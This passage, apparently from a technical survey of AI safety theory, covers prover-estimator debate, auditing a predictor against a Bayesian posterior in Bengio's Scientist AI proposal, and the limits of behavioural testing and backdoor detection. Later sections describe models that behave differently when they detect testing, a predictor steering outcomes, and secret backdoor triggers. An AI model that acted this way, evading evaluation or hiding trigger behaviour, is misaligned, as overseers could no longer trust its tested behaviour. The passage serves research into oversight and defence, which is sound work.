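The prover's bet wins or loses an amount equal to the estimator's error. If the estimator gave a probability of 0.9 to a subclaim that the human judges false, a bet that the estimate was too high wins 0.9, and a bet that it was too low loses 0.9. The estimator loses whatever the prover wins.

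Before the last round, there is no human judgement to settle a bet, so the judge uses the estimator's next set of probabilities. It draws a combination of answers from them, works out whether the subclaim would be true given those answers, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. An estimator that contradicts itself from one round to the next therefore loses money. The prover can bet on the opening probability in the same way. The stakes grow by a factor ρ each round so that the estimator can't profit from an early lie and take only a small loss for it later.

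### One false subclaim that nobody can find

Suppose a prover claims that a program with ten functions has no bugs. Both debaters know from a failed test that exactly one function has a bug, but neither knows which. The estimator assigns probability 0 to the whole program being correct. It gives each function a 10% chance of containing the bug, and so a 90% chance of being correct.

The prover must now pick a function and bet. If it bets that 90% is too low, it wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so its average gain is zero. The opposite bet also has an average gain of zero. If the prover splits the function into ten blocks of code and nobody can tell where the bug would be, the estimator gives each block a 1% chance of containing it. In general, the chosen subclaim is nearly always true, and the estimator's error is then 1/q after one split, 1/q² after two, and so on.

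A prover that could recognise the faulty function would do much better, because it could pick that function, bet on "too high" and win 0.9. The estimator therefore has to know everything the prover knows about the subclaims. In the proof, it can do this by running the prover as a subroutine. In practice, the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, as Irving explains in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the paper. If the prover is a stronger model, it may argue in ways that the estimator can't defend against.

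### What a prover can earn by lying

In outcome indistinguishability terms, the estimator is the predictor and the correct answers to the subclaims are the reference. The distinguishers are small circuits that can run the prover, including the circuits that choose its bets. They receive the estimator's probabilities, so they have sample access. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, there is an estimator against which none of these distinguishers has an advantage above a chosen δ.

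This limits how much the prover can win. If the judge could settle a bet with the correct answer, a bet that won more than δ on average would let the prover tell correct answers from the estimator's, which it cannot do. Settling the bet with the estimator's next probabilities instead changes the average by at most another δ. Over the whole debate, the prover therefore wins at most about (2d + 1)δ from its bets, which we call η.

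The opening payment remains. It is 1/ρ^(d+1) if the coin agrees with the prover's answer. Since the prover can't tell the coin from the correct answer, they agree about as often as the prover is right. If the prover answers a share a of all questions correctly, then

prover's average earnings ≤ a/ρ^(d+1) + η.

This is the soundness part of the theorem, and it holds however the prover splits its claims. In the completeness part, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, even one with unlimited computing power, provided that the prover can answer every subclaim and its arguments are stable, a condition explained below.

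Together, the two parts give the prover an incentive to be honest. A prover that is wrong on a share e of the questions loses e/ρ^(d+1) and can recover at most η, so the most profitable prover is wrong on at most a share ηρ^(d+1) of them. With ρ = 4 and five splits, keeping errors below 1% requires an η of about 0.0000024.

The guarantee holds on average over questions drawn from a stated distribution. An agenda from UK AISI's alignment team warns that learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, but an advanced AI system might choose them strategically.

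### Why honest arguments have to be stable

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a much larger error about the conclusion. More exactly, if the estimator's probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most t, its probability for the conclusion is wrong by at most ρt.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a claim that is true if most published studies support it. If two-thirds of them do, at least a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to change sides to reverse the majority. An estimator that denies the conclusion with certainty must therefore be wrong by at least 1/4 about some supporting study, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, losing any one of them reverses the majority. The estimator can then deny the conclusion with certainty while being wrong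 by only 1/50 about each supporting study, so ρ is 50. When all q subclaims must be true, as with the ten functions, ρ is q.

An example shows how the growing stakes protect an honest prover. Suppose ρ is 4 and there is one split before a human judges a single study. The opening payment is 1/16, a bet on the opening probability pays a quarter of the error, and a bet on a study pays the full error. The claim is true, but the estimator gives it a probability of only 0.6.

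- If the estimator then gives the correct probabilities for the studies, it contradicts its opening error of 0.4 and pays a quarter of that, which is 0.1.
- If it stays consistent, it must be wrong by at least 0.4/4 = 0.1 about some study. The prover picks that study and wins at least 0.1.

The estimator's lie reduces the opening payment by only 0.4/16 = 0.025, so it loses 0.075 overall.

With 50 of 99 studies and the same stakes, lying can be profitable. Suppose the estimator gives the claim a probability of 0 and predicts that exactly one of the 50 supporting studies is wrong. The honest prover then gets no opening payment and wins only 0.02 from its bet, although telling the truth should have earned it at least 0.0625. Raising the stakes factor to 50 would solve this, but with five splits the honest prover's guaranteed earnings would fall from about one part in 4,000 to one in 16 billion,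 leaving very little signal for training.

Stability is therefore necessary for the protocol to be useful, but not for it to be sound. A dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument, because the limit on its reward holds whether or not the argument is stable.

Barnes, commenting on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, doesn't think the protocol solves the original examples of obfuscation. If x really is prime, an honest debater may also argue that none of the ranges contains a factor. The challenge was to accept this honest argument while rejecting the dishonest one of the same form, but the protocol can't reliably reward either. Barnes suggests this problem might be avoided if obfuscated arguments turn out to be rare in practice, or if a better protocol can detect whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw.

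A correction in July 2026 changed the definition of stability. In the 2025 version, the estimator assigned a probability to one subclaim at a time, given the answers already drawn for earlier ones. The definition considered only estimators whose probabilities were all nearly right, whatever those earlier answers were. That left out estimators whose errors are correlated. Suppose all the studies support a claim, but the estimator assigns a 10% chance that none of them do. Its probability for the first study is wrong by only 0.1. But whenever the answer drawn for the first study is that it doesn't support the claim, the estimator gives every other study zero probability of supporting it.

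The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability and allows the errors to depend on each other in any way, so it covers this estimator. It also allows ρ to be above 1. The original theorem required errors to shrink on the way to the conclusion, which excluded any argument whose errors can add up. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but the honest prover earns less.

### Independent evidence

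One way to make an argument stable is to support every step with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. If 99 independent pieces are each right two-thirds of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If the pieces all rely on the same dataset, the majority may be right only two-thirds of the time.

The protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent. If it isn't, the debate may correctly establish what most of the evidence suggests even though the original claim is false. Independence is therefore required for soundness on the original claim, but not on the majority vote. UK AISI lists this as a separate research problem, partly because human judges tend to share the same biases.

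It also expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable step. For example, a prover might begin by restating a vague question more precisely. If the restatement is wrong, later evidence won't help. The theorem assumes that everyone, including the estimator, knows the answers to such steps, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

### The size of the estimator

The estimator in the corrected proof is a circuit of order

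q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question. Each operation in the circuit can be a call to the prover. The exponential factor is there because q subclaims have 2^q possible combinations of answers. The number of corrections in the proof grows with the square of 2^q, and writing out the whole distribution multiplies the size by 2^q again. The factor d² comes from dividing the permitted earnings η among the rounds.

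The factor q · 2^(3q) is 1,536 for three subclaims, about 10 billion for ten, and about 10⁹¹ for a vote among 99 studies. The vote is the example that best illustrates stability, but the theorem is of no practical use for it unless the prover can divide the vote into much smaller steps.

A method from *Beyond Bernoulli* would make the size grow only in proportion to 2^q, but it adds a factor that grows with the number of possible provers. For neural networks, that factor is about equal to the number of weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore accept a larger power of 2^q to get a bound that doesn't depend on the number of possible provers.

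The estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's only in a theoretical sense. If each step is a majority vote among three subclaims that are all true, ρ is 1.5, and after ten successive splits the full argument has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, pieces at the bottom. To keep the prover's errors below 1%, the bound on the estimator's size is about 10¹³ times n, ignoring constants, so checking all the pieces would take far less computation.

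As debates get deeper, the estimator eventually requires less computation if ρ² is less than q, because its size grows roughly as ρ^(2d) and the number of pieces as q^d. In this example, with questions of 1,000 bits, this happens only after more than 100 splits. These are upper bounds, and a smaller estimator may exist. UK AISI asks whether researchers can remove any of the factors or prove that they are necessary.

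### An estimator that exists but can't be built this way

Finding the estimator is a more serious problem. The proof constructs it with a version of the audit-and-update procedure, which has to compare the estimator's probabilities with the correct answers before each correction. In a debate about hard questions, there are no records of the correct answers to the subclaims, and working them out takes exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their algorithm "cannot be run".

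The finished estimator can still be small, because the number of corrections is limited. The theorem therefore shows that for every dishonest prover, some estimator of limited size could keep the prover's reward low, but it gives no feasible way to produce that estimator.

UK AISI thinks an exponential-time algorithm is probably necessary in general. It asks for a proof or a counterexample, and for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time algorithm would work. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau suggests that the mere existence of small estimators may be too weak a result to matter in practice.

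Developers would presumably train the estimator instead of constructing it as in the proof. Its lost bets would show which of its probabilities were wrong, without anyone knowing the correct answer to every subclaim. Since the right estimator depends on the prover, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. But they don't prove that such training finds an estimator good enough for the theorem.

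This also makes the results of training hard to interpret. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging the success of training by how much the prover earns, since a prover that often lies should earn less than an honest one. This test works only if the estimator is close to the best possible response. Against a poorly trained estimator, high earnings could mean that the prover is honest or that it has found errors to exploit.

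*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train both debaters. Two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, debated answers to questions about long reading passages. Larger models judged whether the subclaims were true, and the estimator trained directly on these judgements. This should have been easier than learning only from bets, but the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% over up to 100 rounds of training. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed to become reliably calibrated. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities were near 0.5 at every level, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

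Guan and Hou attribute the failures to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn, rather than simply to scale. Their experiment can't establish this because the models were small and the debates were shallow. The prover also hardly changed during training, so the estimator never faced an opponent that had learned to exploit it, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show that even ordinary calibration on subclaims can be difficult, and the theorem requires much more than ordinary calibration.

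Irving's assessment was similar to Barnes's. In the 2026 interview, a year after the first version of the paper, Irving said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

### Debate without an estimator

For stable arguments, a debate may not need an estimator. Li, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a protocol in which the prover states an answer to every subclaim. A challenger then calculates ρ, the sensitivity of the conclusion to errors in those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

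In the example with two-thirds of the studies, the challenger picks one of the supporting studies at random. If the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those studies don't support it, so the challenger has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false subclaim. In general, the chance is at least 1/ρ in each round and at least 1/ρᵈ over a debate of d rounds. With ρ = 4 and five splits, the chance is at least one in 1,024, so about 3,100 repeated debates will expose a lie with 95% probability. By comparison, the full argument has about 9.5 billion pieces if each split has 99 subclaims.

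The challenger needs to understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't have to judge whether any subclaim is true or give probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. It can compute its strategy, and the same strategy works against every prover. The guarantee holds for each question rather than on average over questions. The protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, so it has the same difficulty with unstable honest arguments. The prover must still be able to answer all the subclaims.

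Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. Suppose every step of the best available argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. For any checker that asks m questions, they construct a second set of human judgements that reverses the conclusion but differs from the first mostly on questions the checker rarely asks. The checker's advantage in telling the two sets apart is at most m/ρᵈ, where d is the number of splits. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a checker that is right at least 95% of the time on both sets must ask at least 922 questions.

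Shamir's interactive proofs for PSPACE avoid such limits by using the internal structure of the computation they check. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the same for human judgement, since that would require something like reading its code.

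## Matching a Bayesian posterior that cannot be computed

Debate is meant to produce correct answers. A more modest aim is to report how probable each answer is given the evidence so far, with a Bayesian posterior as the reference. In a 2025 problem statement, UK AISI asks whether the results on prover-estimator debate have counterparts for this reference. It suggests settling for outcome indistinguishability from the true posterior, because exact inference takes exponential time in general.

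### Why posteriors are hard to compute

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given only its direct causes. Inference means finding the probability of one variable given the observed values of others, such as the probability of lung cancer given a shadow on an X-ray.

A network can also encode a logic puzzle. Take a 3-SAT formula with N variables and represent each variable by a fair coin. Add a node for each condition, which is true exactly when the coins satisfy it, and a final node F, which is true when all the conditions are. Then

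Pr[F is true] = (number of solutions) / 2ᴺ.

Anyone who can tell whether this probability is above 0 can solve 3-SAT. Exact inference is therefore NP-hard, as Gregory Cooper proved in 1990. Computing the probability exactly means counting the solutions, which seems even harder.

Approximation is hard too. Suppose a method always estimates probabilities to within less than 1/2, and we use it to estimate the probability that the first coin is heads, given that F is true. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the true probability is above 0, so some solution has heads. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 1, so some solution has tails. We fix the coin to that value and repeat with the next coin. If F has a solution, we find one after N estimates. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, state that approximation "in any sense" is NP-hard,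 even with a single observation.

Efficient approximation is possible, however, for networks in which every probability is bounded away from 0, as Dagum and Luby showed, according to Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*. The simplest method is to simulate the network many times and keep the runs that match the observations. If each of k observations has a probability of at least u whatever its causes, at least a share uᵏ of the runs will match. With u = 0.1, that is one run in 1,000 for three observations but possibly only one in 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred, so this method is little help with a large dataset.

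### What survives the refutation of ETH

These hardness results don't depend on ETH. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, had already pointed out that an algorithm for 3-SAT could refute ETH without refuting P ≠ NP. But UK AISI's phrase "exponential time" is now too strong for the networks described above, because Anthropic's algorithm counts solutions in less than exponential time and the posterior for a coin is a ratio of two such counts. There is still no polynomial-time method unless P = NP.

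Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. The standard exact method takes time proportional to the network's size but exponential in its treewidth. For 1,000 yes-or-no variables, it needs roughly two million steps at a treewidth of 10 and 10³³ at a treewidth of 100. The ETH-based proof by Kwisthout and colleagues no longer supports its conclusion that no polynomial-time algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth.

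*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion from two other assumptions. One is that some problems in NP need circuits of more than polynomial size. The other is a hypothesis about how large a grid every graph of a given treewidth must contain. In *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022) use a separate conjecture to argue that deterministic inference needs memory exponential in a measure related to treewidth.

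| Result | Assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time exact inference | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No polynomial-time approximation to within less than 1/2 | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Cost grows faster than any polynomial in the treewidth | Circuit assumption and grid hypothesis | Stands |
| No polynomial-time algorithm for arbitrary networks of large treewidth (Kwisthout and colleagues) | ETH | Loses its support |
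| Exponential memory (Bodlaender and colleagues) | A separate conjecture | Not directly affected |

In practice, nothing has changed yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### The Scientist AI predictor

The most developed proposal for matching a posterior is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal. Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that understands the world but has no goals in it. Their 2026 paper sets out requirements for such a system but leaves the full algorithm to later work.

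The first step is to rewrite the training data as true statements. If a leaflet claims that two drugs are safe together, the dataset records that the leaflet makes this claim, which is true even if the claim is wrong. Whether the drugs are safe together becomes a separate statement whose truth is unknown. Only measurements, program outputs and proofs are recorded as direct facts. A second trained component, the Explainer, generates hidden facts that might account for the leaflet, which must always include whether its claim is true. This trains the predictor to judge whether claims are true as well as to predict what people write.

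Let D be the finished dataset and P₀ a prior over causal models of the world, written as programs, with shorter programs more probable. The target is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D),

the probability of statement y in context x after conditioning on all the data. The predictor's answer is Q(y | x). Training minimises an objective that is zero only when Q equals P on every query.

The second requirement is that training ignore the consequences of deployment. Developers may ask the predictor what its answers would cause, but they may not reward it or choose between versions of it based on the effects of those answers. If they later observe the effects, they can add them to the dataset for a new training run.

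A simplified version of an example in the paper shows what this is meant to prevent. A counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by one each round. If a predictor publishes a probability q between 1/4 and 3/4 that the counter will go up, the counter goes up with probability q. The predictor could steer the counter to 10 by forecasting 3/4 whenever it is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Each forecast would equal the true probability, so comparing forecasts with outcomes could not expose the steering.

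Bengio and colleagues express the requirement as a symmetry. Training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a reshuffling of the future that leaves the prior unchanged. In the example, swapping up and down is such a reshuffling. A predictor with the same symmetry must give forecasts at 5 and −5 that add up to 1, but the steering predictor gives 3/4 at both. The symmetry doesn't rule out steering towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is. The condition applies to training and not to the trained predictor, since an imperfect predictor will make asymmetric errors. Bengio and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to test from outside. In an earlier version of the introduction, they wrote that the predictor "has no stake" in outcomes. In the July revision they changed this to "is given no stake", which describes the training and makes a weaker claim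 about the result.

### The guardrail and the safety bound

A guardrail checks each answer before release. The earlier filter used a fixed threshold for the probability of harm, p. This one predicts how much releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase is at least α. Doubling the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the log-odds by about 0.69, and so does doubling it from one in a million to two in a million.

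Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its whole deployment would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. The exact posterior is the judge of this. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under random initialisation, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, is

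Pr[training produces a dangerous predictor] ≤ C × R.

The bound follows because the probability on the left is the sum over bands of Pr[band] × Pr[dangerous | band], each second factor is at most C × R, and the band probabilities add up to 1. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the bound is one in a million.

The theorem assumes only that a finite C exists for every band and every training step, and that training reaches no predictor that was impossible at the start. The strength of its guarantee depends on the size of C × R. If training could turn a share of one in a billion into a certainty, C would be a billion and the bound would be 1. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R is directly computable in practice.

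The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared this to playing Go at random. If one move in 100 is good enough and a win takes about 100 such moves, the chance of winning is about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet Go programs learn to win, because their training rewards winning. So rarity is not enough, and the argument also requires that training contain no signal that points towards harm, which is why C should be small.

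The paper also argues, more simply, that with enough computation the predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the exact posterior. This argument doesn't depend on C or R, but it assumes that such a guardrail is safe over a whole deployment. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of harm by just under 0.01 and the effects add up. After 1,000 answers, the probability of a harm would rise from one in a million to about 2%.

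The theorem covers only harm from goals hidden in the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation;
- misuse and adversarial queries;
- a prior or dataset that someone has engineered to cause harm;
- agents built on top of the predictor, and several predictors interacting.

### Indistinguishability from the posterior

Neither argument uses distinguishers. One relies on approximating the posterior, and the other on the rarity of dangerous predictors. To state UK AISI's alternative, draw a query (x, y) from a fixed distribution. Let b* be 1 with probability P(y | x), and let b̃ be 1 with probability Q(y | x). The predictor is indistinguishable from the posterior if every distinguisher A in the class satisfies

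|Pr[A(x, y, b*; Q) = 1] − Pr[A(x, y, b̃; Q) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Approximation is a stronger property than indistinguishability. If Q is within δ of P on all but a fraction β of queries, the average gap is at most δ + β, and no distinguisher of any size can have an advantage above that bound. Bengio and colleagues assume that δ and β shrink towards 0 as training continues. The hardness results show that no efficient method can guarantee this for every network, though it might still hold for typical queries.

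Being indistinguishable from the posterior may require much less computation than computing it. The size bounds for audit-and-update hold for any reference, so a predictor of moderate size can pass distinguishers that receive only its prediction, even if computing the posterior would take longer than the age of the universe.

As with the hidden halves, such a predictor can miss facts that take a long deduction to find. An exact posterior gives probability 1 to anything that follows logically from the data, including a flaw in a program whose code is in the dataset. If 5% of programs have a flaw and no efficient procedure can tell which, a predictor that gives every program a 5% chance of being flawed will pass as indistinguishable from the exact posterior.

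### Why real outcomes are the wrong test

An audit needs samples from the reference. When the reference is nature, the auditor can wait for outcomes and use those as samples. But outcomes are not a reliable way to check whether a predictor matches a Bayesian posterior, because even a correct posterior may disagree with the world.

Suppose a factory buys a batch of valves. In half of all batches, 90% of the valves fail within a year, and in the other half, 10% do. Before any tests, the posterior probability that a given valve will fail is 50%. If the batch is a bad one, the distinguisher that accepts failures accepts 90% of real outcomes and 50% of those simulated from the posterior. Its advantage is therefore 0.4, and the exact posterior fails the audit. A predictor that gives every valve a 90% chance of failing passes, though it is 40 percentage points away from the posterior.

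More generally, if a predictor passes an audit against real outcomes, each distinguisher's advantage in separating the predictor from the posterior is within ε of its advantage in separating nature from the posterior. The audit can therefore confirm that the predictor matches the posterior only where the posterior already matches the world. The posterior moves closer to the world as data accumulate. After three failures in three tests, for example, the posterior probability that the next valve fails is 89.9%. The gap remains where data are scarce, as they are for new kinds of catastrophe.

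Using nature as the reference instead would not solve this, because many important questions have no observable outcome. For example, nobody can observe a person's true intentions or what would have happened if the guardrail had not blocked an action.

Samples from the posterior would be enough for an audit, even without its exact probabilities. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* points out that some distributions are easy to sample but hard to compute. But posteriors can be hard to sample too. In the 3-SAT network, sampling the coins given that F is true means finding a solution to the formula. Approximate samplers often work well, but an auditor usually can't tell whether one has missed an important group of explanations. The estimator in debate is hard to build for a similar reason, because it requires correct answers that nobody has.

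### Partial checks

A predictor that matches a true posterior must give coherent answers, meaning answers that obey the laws of probability. Suppose a predictor gives a 15% chance that two drugs interact, a 90% chance of harm if they do and a 1% chance of harm if they don't. The overall chance of harm is then 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.01, or about 14%. If the predictor answers 2% when asked for it directly, at least one of its four answers differs from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues suggest related tests with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and entailments. These tests require only querying the predictor, but a predictor that ignored the data could pass them all by reporting a coherent prior.

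An auditor can take the data into account by comparing two specific theories, each written as a program. If one program is two bits longer than the other, a prior that halves with each bit makes the longer one a quarter as probable. If the longer program assigns the data 100 times the probability that the shorter one does, the posterior odds are 25 to 1 in its favour. This calculation requires only the probability that each of the two theories assigns to the data. The full posterior is intractable because it requires a sum over all the other theories, and the comparison doesn't test the predictor on those.

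For networks of low treewidth, the auditor can compute the posterior, simulate as many outcomes as needed and run any distinguisher. For larger problems, the auditor can test on simulated data instead. In the valve example, the auditor picks a batch type at random, simulates three tests and records the type as the correct answer. Among simulated cases with the same test results, the two types occur in exactly the posterior proportions. Statisticians call this method simulation-based calibration.

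Neither method tests the posterior for the real dataset. A predictor might handle small networks with a technique that fails on large ones. Because Scientist AI learns from one fixed dataset, an auditor with simulated datasets would have to repeat the training on each one. This would test the training procedure but not the finished predictor.

Forecasts can eventually be compared with real outcomes. If they do badly, either the predictor has missed the posterior or the posterior was wrong about the world, and the outcomes alone don't show which. Using outcomes to choose a predictor also conflicts with the training rule. A developer who discards predictors until one does well after deployment is selecting them by the effects of their answers, which could favour a predictor that steers the counter. Keeping forecasts sealed until the outcome would remove that incentive, but Bengio and colleagues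 still allow developers to choose between versions only by measures computed from the fixed dataset.

### Criticisms and replies

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post about an earlier version of the proposal, argues that a predictor without goals could still give dangerous advice. If someone asked it how to cure cancer, it might describe how to build an AI agent that would cure it. The guardrail is meant to catch such answers by estimating the harm from releasing them, but it can catch them only if the designers' definition of harm covers the agent's effects.

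The post also argues that nobody can learn what causes what by observation alone. One commenter replied that simple assumptions help, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The author answered that this would only produce an index of human knowledge. However, the dataset can include people's experiments, and a randomised trial is an action even if the predictor didn't choose it. Bengio and colleagues also allow separate, audited code to search for new information. The post's objection is stronger as a point about speed, because a system that chooses its own experiments may learn faster.

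A third objection is that human text would teach the predictor to imitate human characters, including malicious ones. The intended remedy is to record text as something a person said, which works only if the predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "people say X". Bengio said the hardest part of the plan might be keeping the meaning of the hidden statements from drifting. He had arguments against such drift but couldn't rule it out, and suggested testing for it. He also said that the predictor might have learned things that don't show up in its answers, though with enough data and computation its confident answers should be trustworthy.

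The accuracy argument also requires at least one causal model in the prior to be correct. This is plausible because the prior covers programs of any length, but the correct model may be so long that it has almost no weight until there is a great deal of data. Until then, a guardrail could follow the posterior perfectly and still approve a harmful action.

The most serious worry is a predictor that is accurate almost everywhere but underestimates harm on exactly the queries that a harmful plan depends on. If it gives 10,000 such answers among 10 billion, or one in a million, no distinguisher can have an advantage above 0.000001, and an ordinary average loss barely changes. Bengio and colleagues require extra training weight on safety queries. If 10 million of the queries concern safety and together receive a tenth of the weight, the bad answers carry one ten-thousandth of the total weight,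 a hundred times more than before but still small.

Their main reply is that such predictors are extremely rare. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, which requires the guardrail to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single underlying mistake could cause every error. If one predictor in a million classified this chatbot as harmless in all circumstances, R would be at least about one in a million, provided those predictors were as common in some loss band. They accept in an appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors align with the ways predictors of similar loss typically differ.

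Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands. The search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. Random sampling is also difficult, because a randomly initialised predictor almost never has a loss as low as a trained one.

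## What output checks leave unseen, and whether understanding the model would show it

The rare errors that threaten Scientist AI are a problem for any guarantee about averages. Outcome indistinguishability can bound a predictor's average harm rate without anyone understanding how the predictor works. But a predictor that is harmless on nearly all inputs and disastrous on a few can also pass the test, and looking inside it might reveal a danger that checking its outputs misses.

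### Behaviour on rare inputs

A predictor can do anything on a share ε of inputs and still pass, even when the check has access to its code, as long as it matches its reference on the rest. For a system that handles 10 million requests a day, an ε of 0.0001 leaves 1,000 of them unconstrained. Those could be a random assortment, every request from one hospital, or every request to review the safety of another AI system. Even an ε of one in a billion leaves one unconstrained request every 100 days.

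A smaller ε helps against failures that random testing will eventually find, but hardly helps against a secret phrase that triggers a failure. If the phrase amounts to 64 random bits, an auditor who runs 10 million random tests a day should expect to wait about five billion years to hit it, while someone who knows the phrase can type it in on the first day. Under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient inspector can miss such failures on rare inputs even with access to the code.

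### Policies that differ only outside the tests

A broader objection is that finite tests can't identify how a model will behave elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states it as a theorem with three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
2. The model can respond to signals that correlate with being tested.
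3. Two possible policies for the model agree in every tested situation but differ in others.

No behavioural test can then determine which of the two policies the model has, because both policies produce any given set of test results with the same probability. A distinguisher given only these results therefore has an advantage of zero.

The conclusion depends mainly on the third assumption, which the second makes plausible. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain what rules out the second policy, such as a tendency of training to produce simple behaviour. To show that such policies can occur, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned the small language model Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of a test and to behave differently when the signs were only implicit.

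Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with an agent that must cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in actual use do. The tests can't distinguish an agent that avoids lava everywhere from one that relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them, or from one that takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't.

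One reply is that outcome indistinguishability certifies only outputs, so it doesn't matter why an agent stays on the path if it does so as often as the reference. If the auditor draws layouts from actual use, half of them have no guardrails, and the two unreliable agents soon fail. The objection is therefore strongest against the assumption that deployment inputs follow the same distribution as the comparison inputs.

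Santos-Grueiro also gives a bound that supports this reply. Let V be the largest difference, over all sets of actions, between the agent's probability of acting that way in tests and in use. Let I be the amount of information that the agent's observations carry about which of the two it is in. Then

V ≤ √(2I).

In the lava example, I is about 0.22 (using natural logarithms), so V is at most 0.66. The true limit is 0.5, because half of the layouts in use look just like the tests. If the observations carried no information, the agent would have to behave the same way in testing and in use.

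Perfect matching is difficult in practice, since real requests can mention events that happened after the tests. Near-perfect matching still has the problem with averages. If only one layout in a million lacked guardrails, the agent's average behaviour could differ between tests and use by at most one in a million, but a fall might matter most in that one layout.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that identifying a model's policy would require evidence from inside the model. Such evidence has limits too. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent an adversary might have modified, whether that agent will ever violate a safety property. The question becomes tractable when it covers only a fixed number of steps.

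### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, the trigger. Instead of asking an auditor to find the trigger, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise it when someone uses it. They define a game for functions that answer 0 or 1:

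1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

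The defender has the function's full description and can win half the time by guessing. The trigger has to be random and chosen after f. Otherwise, the attacker could give the original function the odd behaviour and present the normal function as the altered version, and the defender couldn't tell which was which.

With unlimited computation, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension d, the measure of richness from the section on auditing. The defender's chance of losing is of order dε. To achieve this, the defender evaluates the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that at least 80% of such samples contain no altered outputs. A learning algorithm then uses these outputs to predict what the function should output on the suspect input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's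 actual output.

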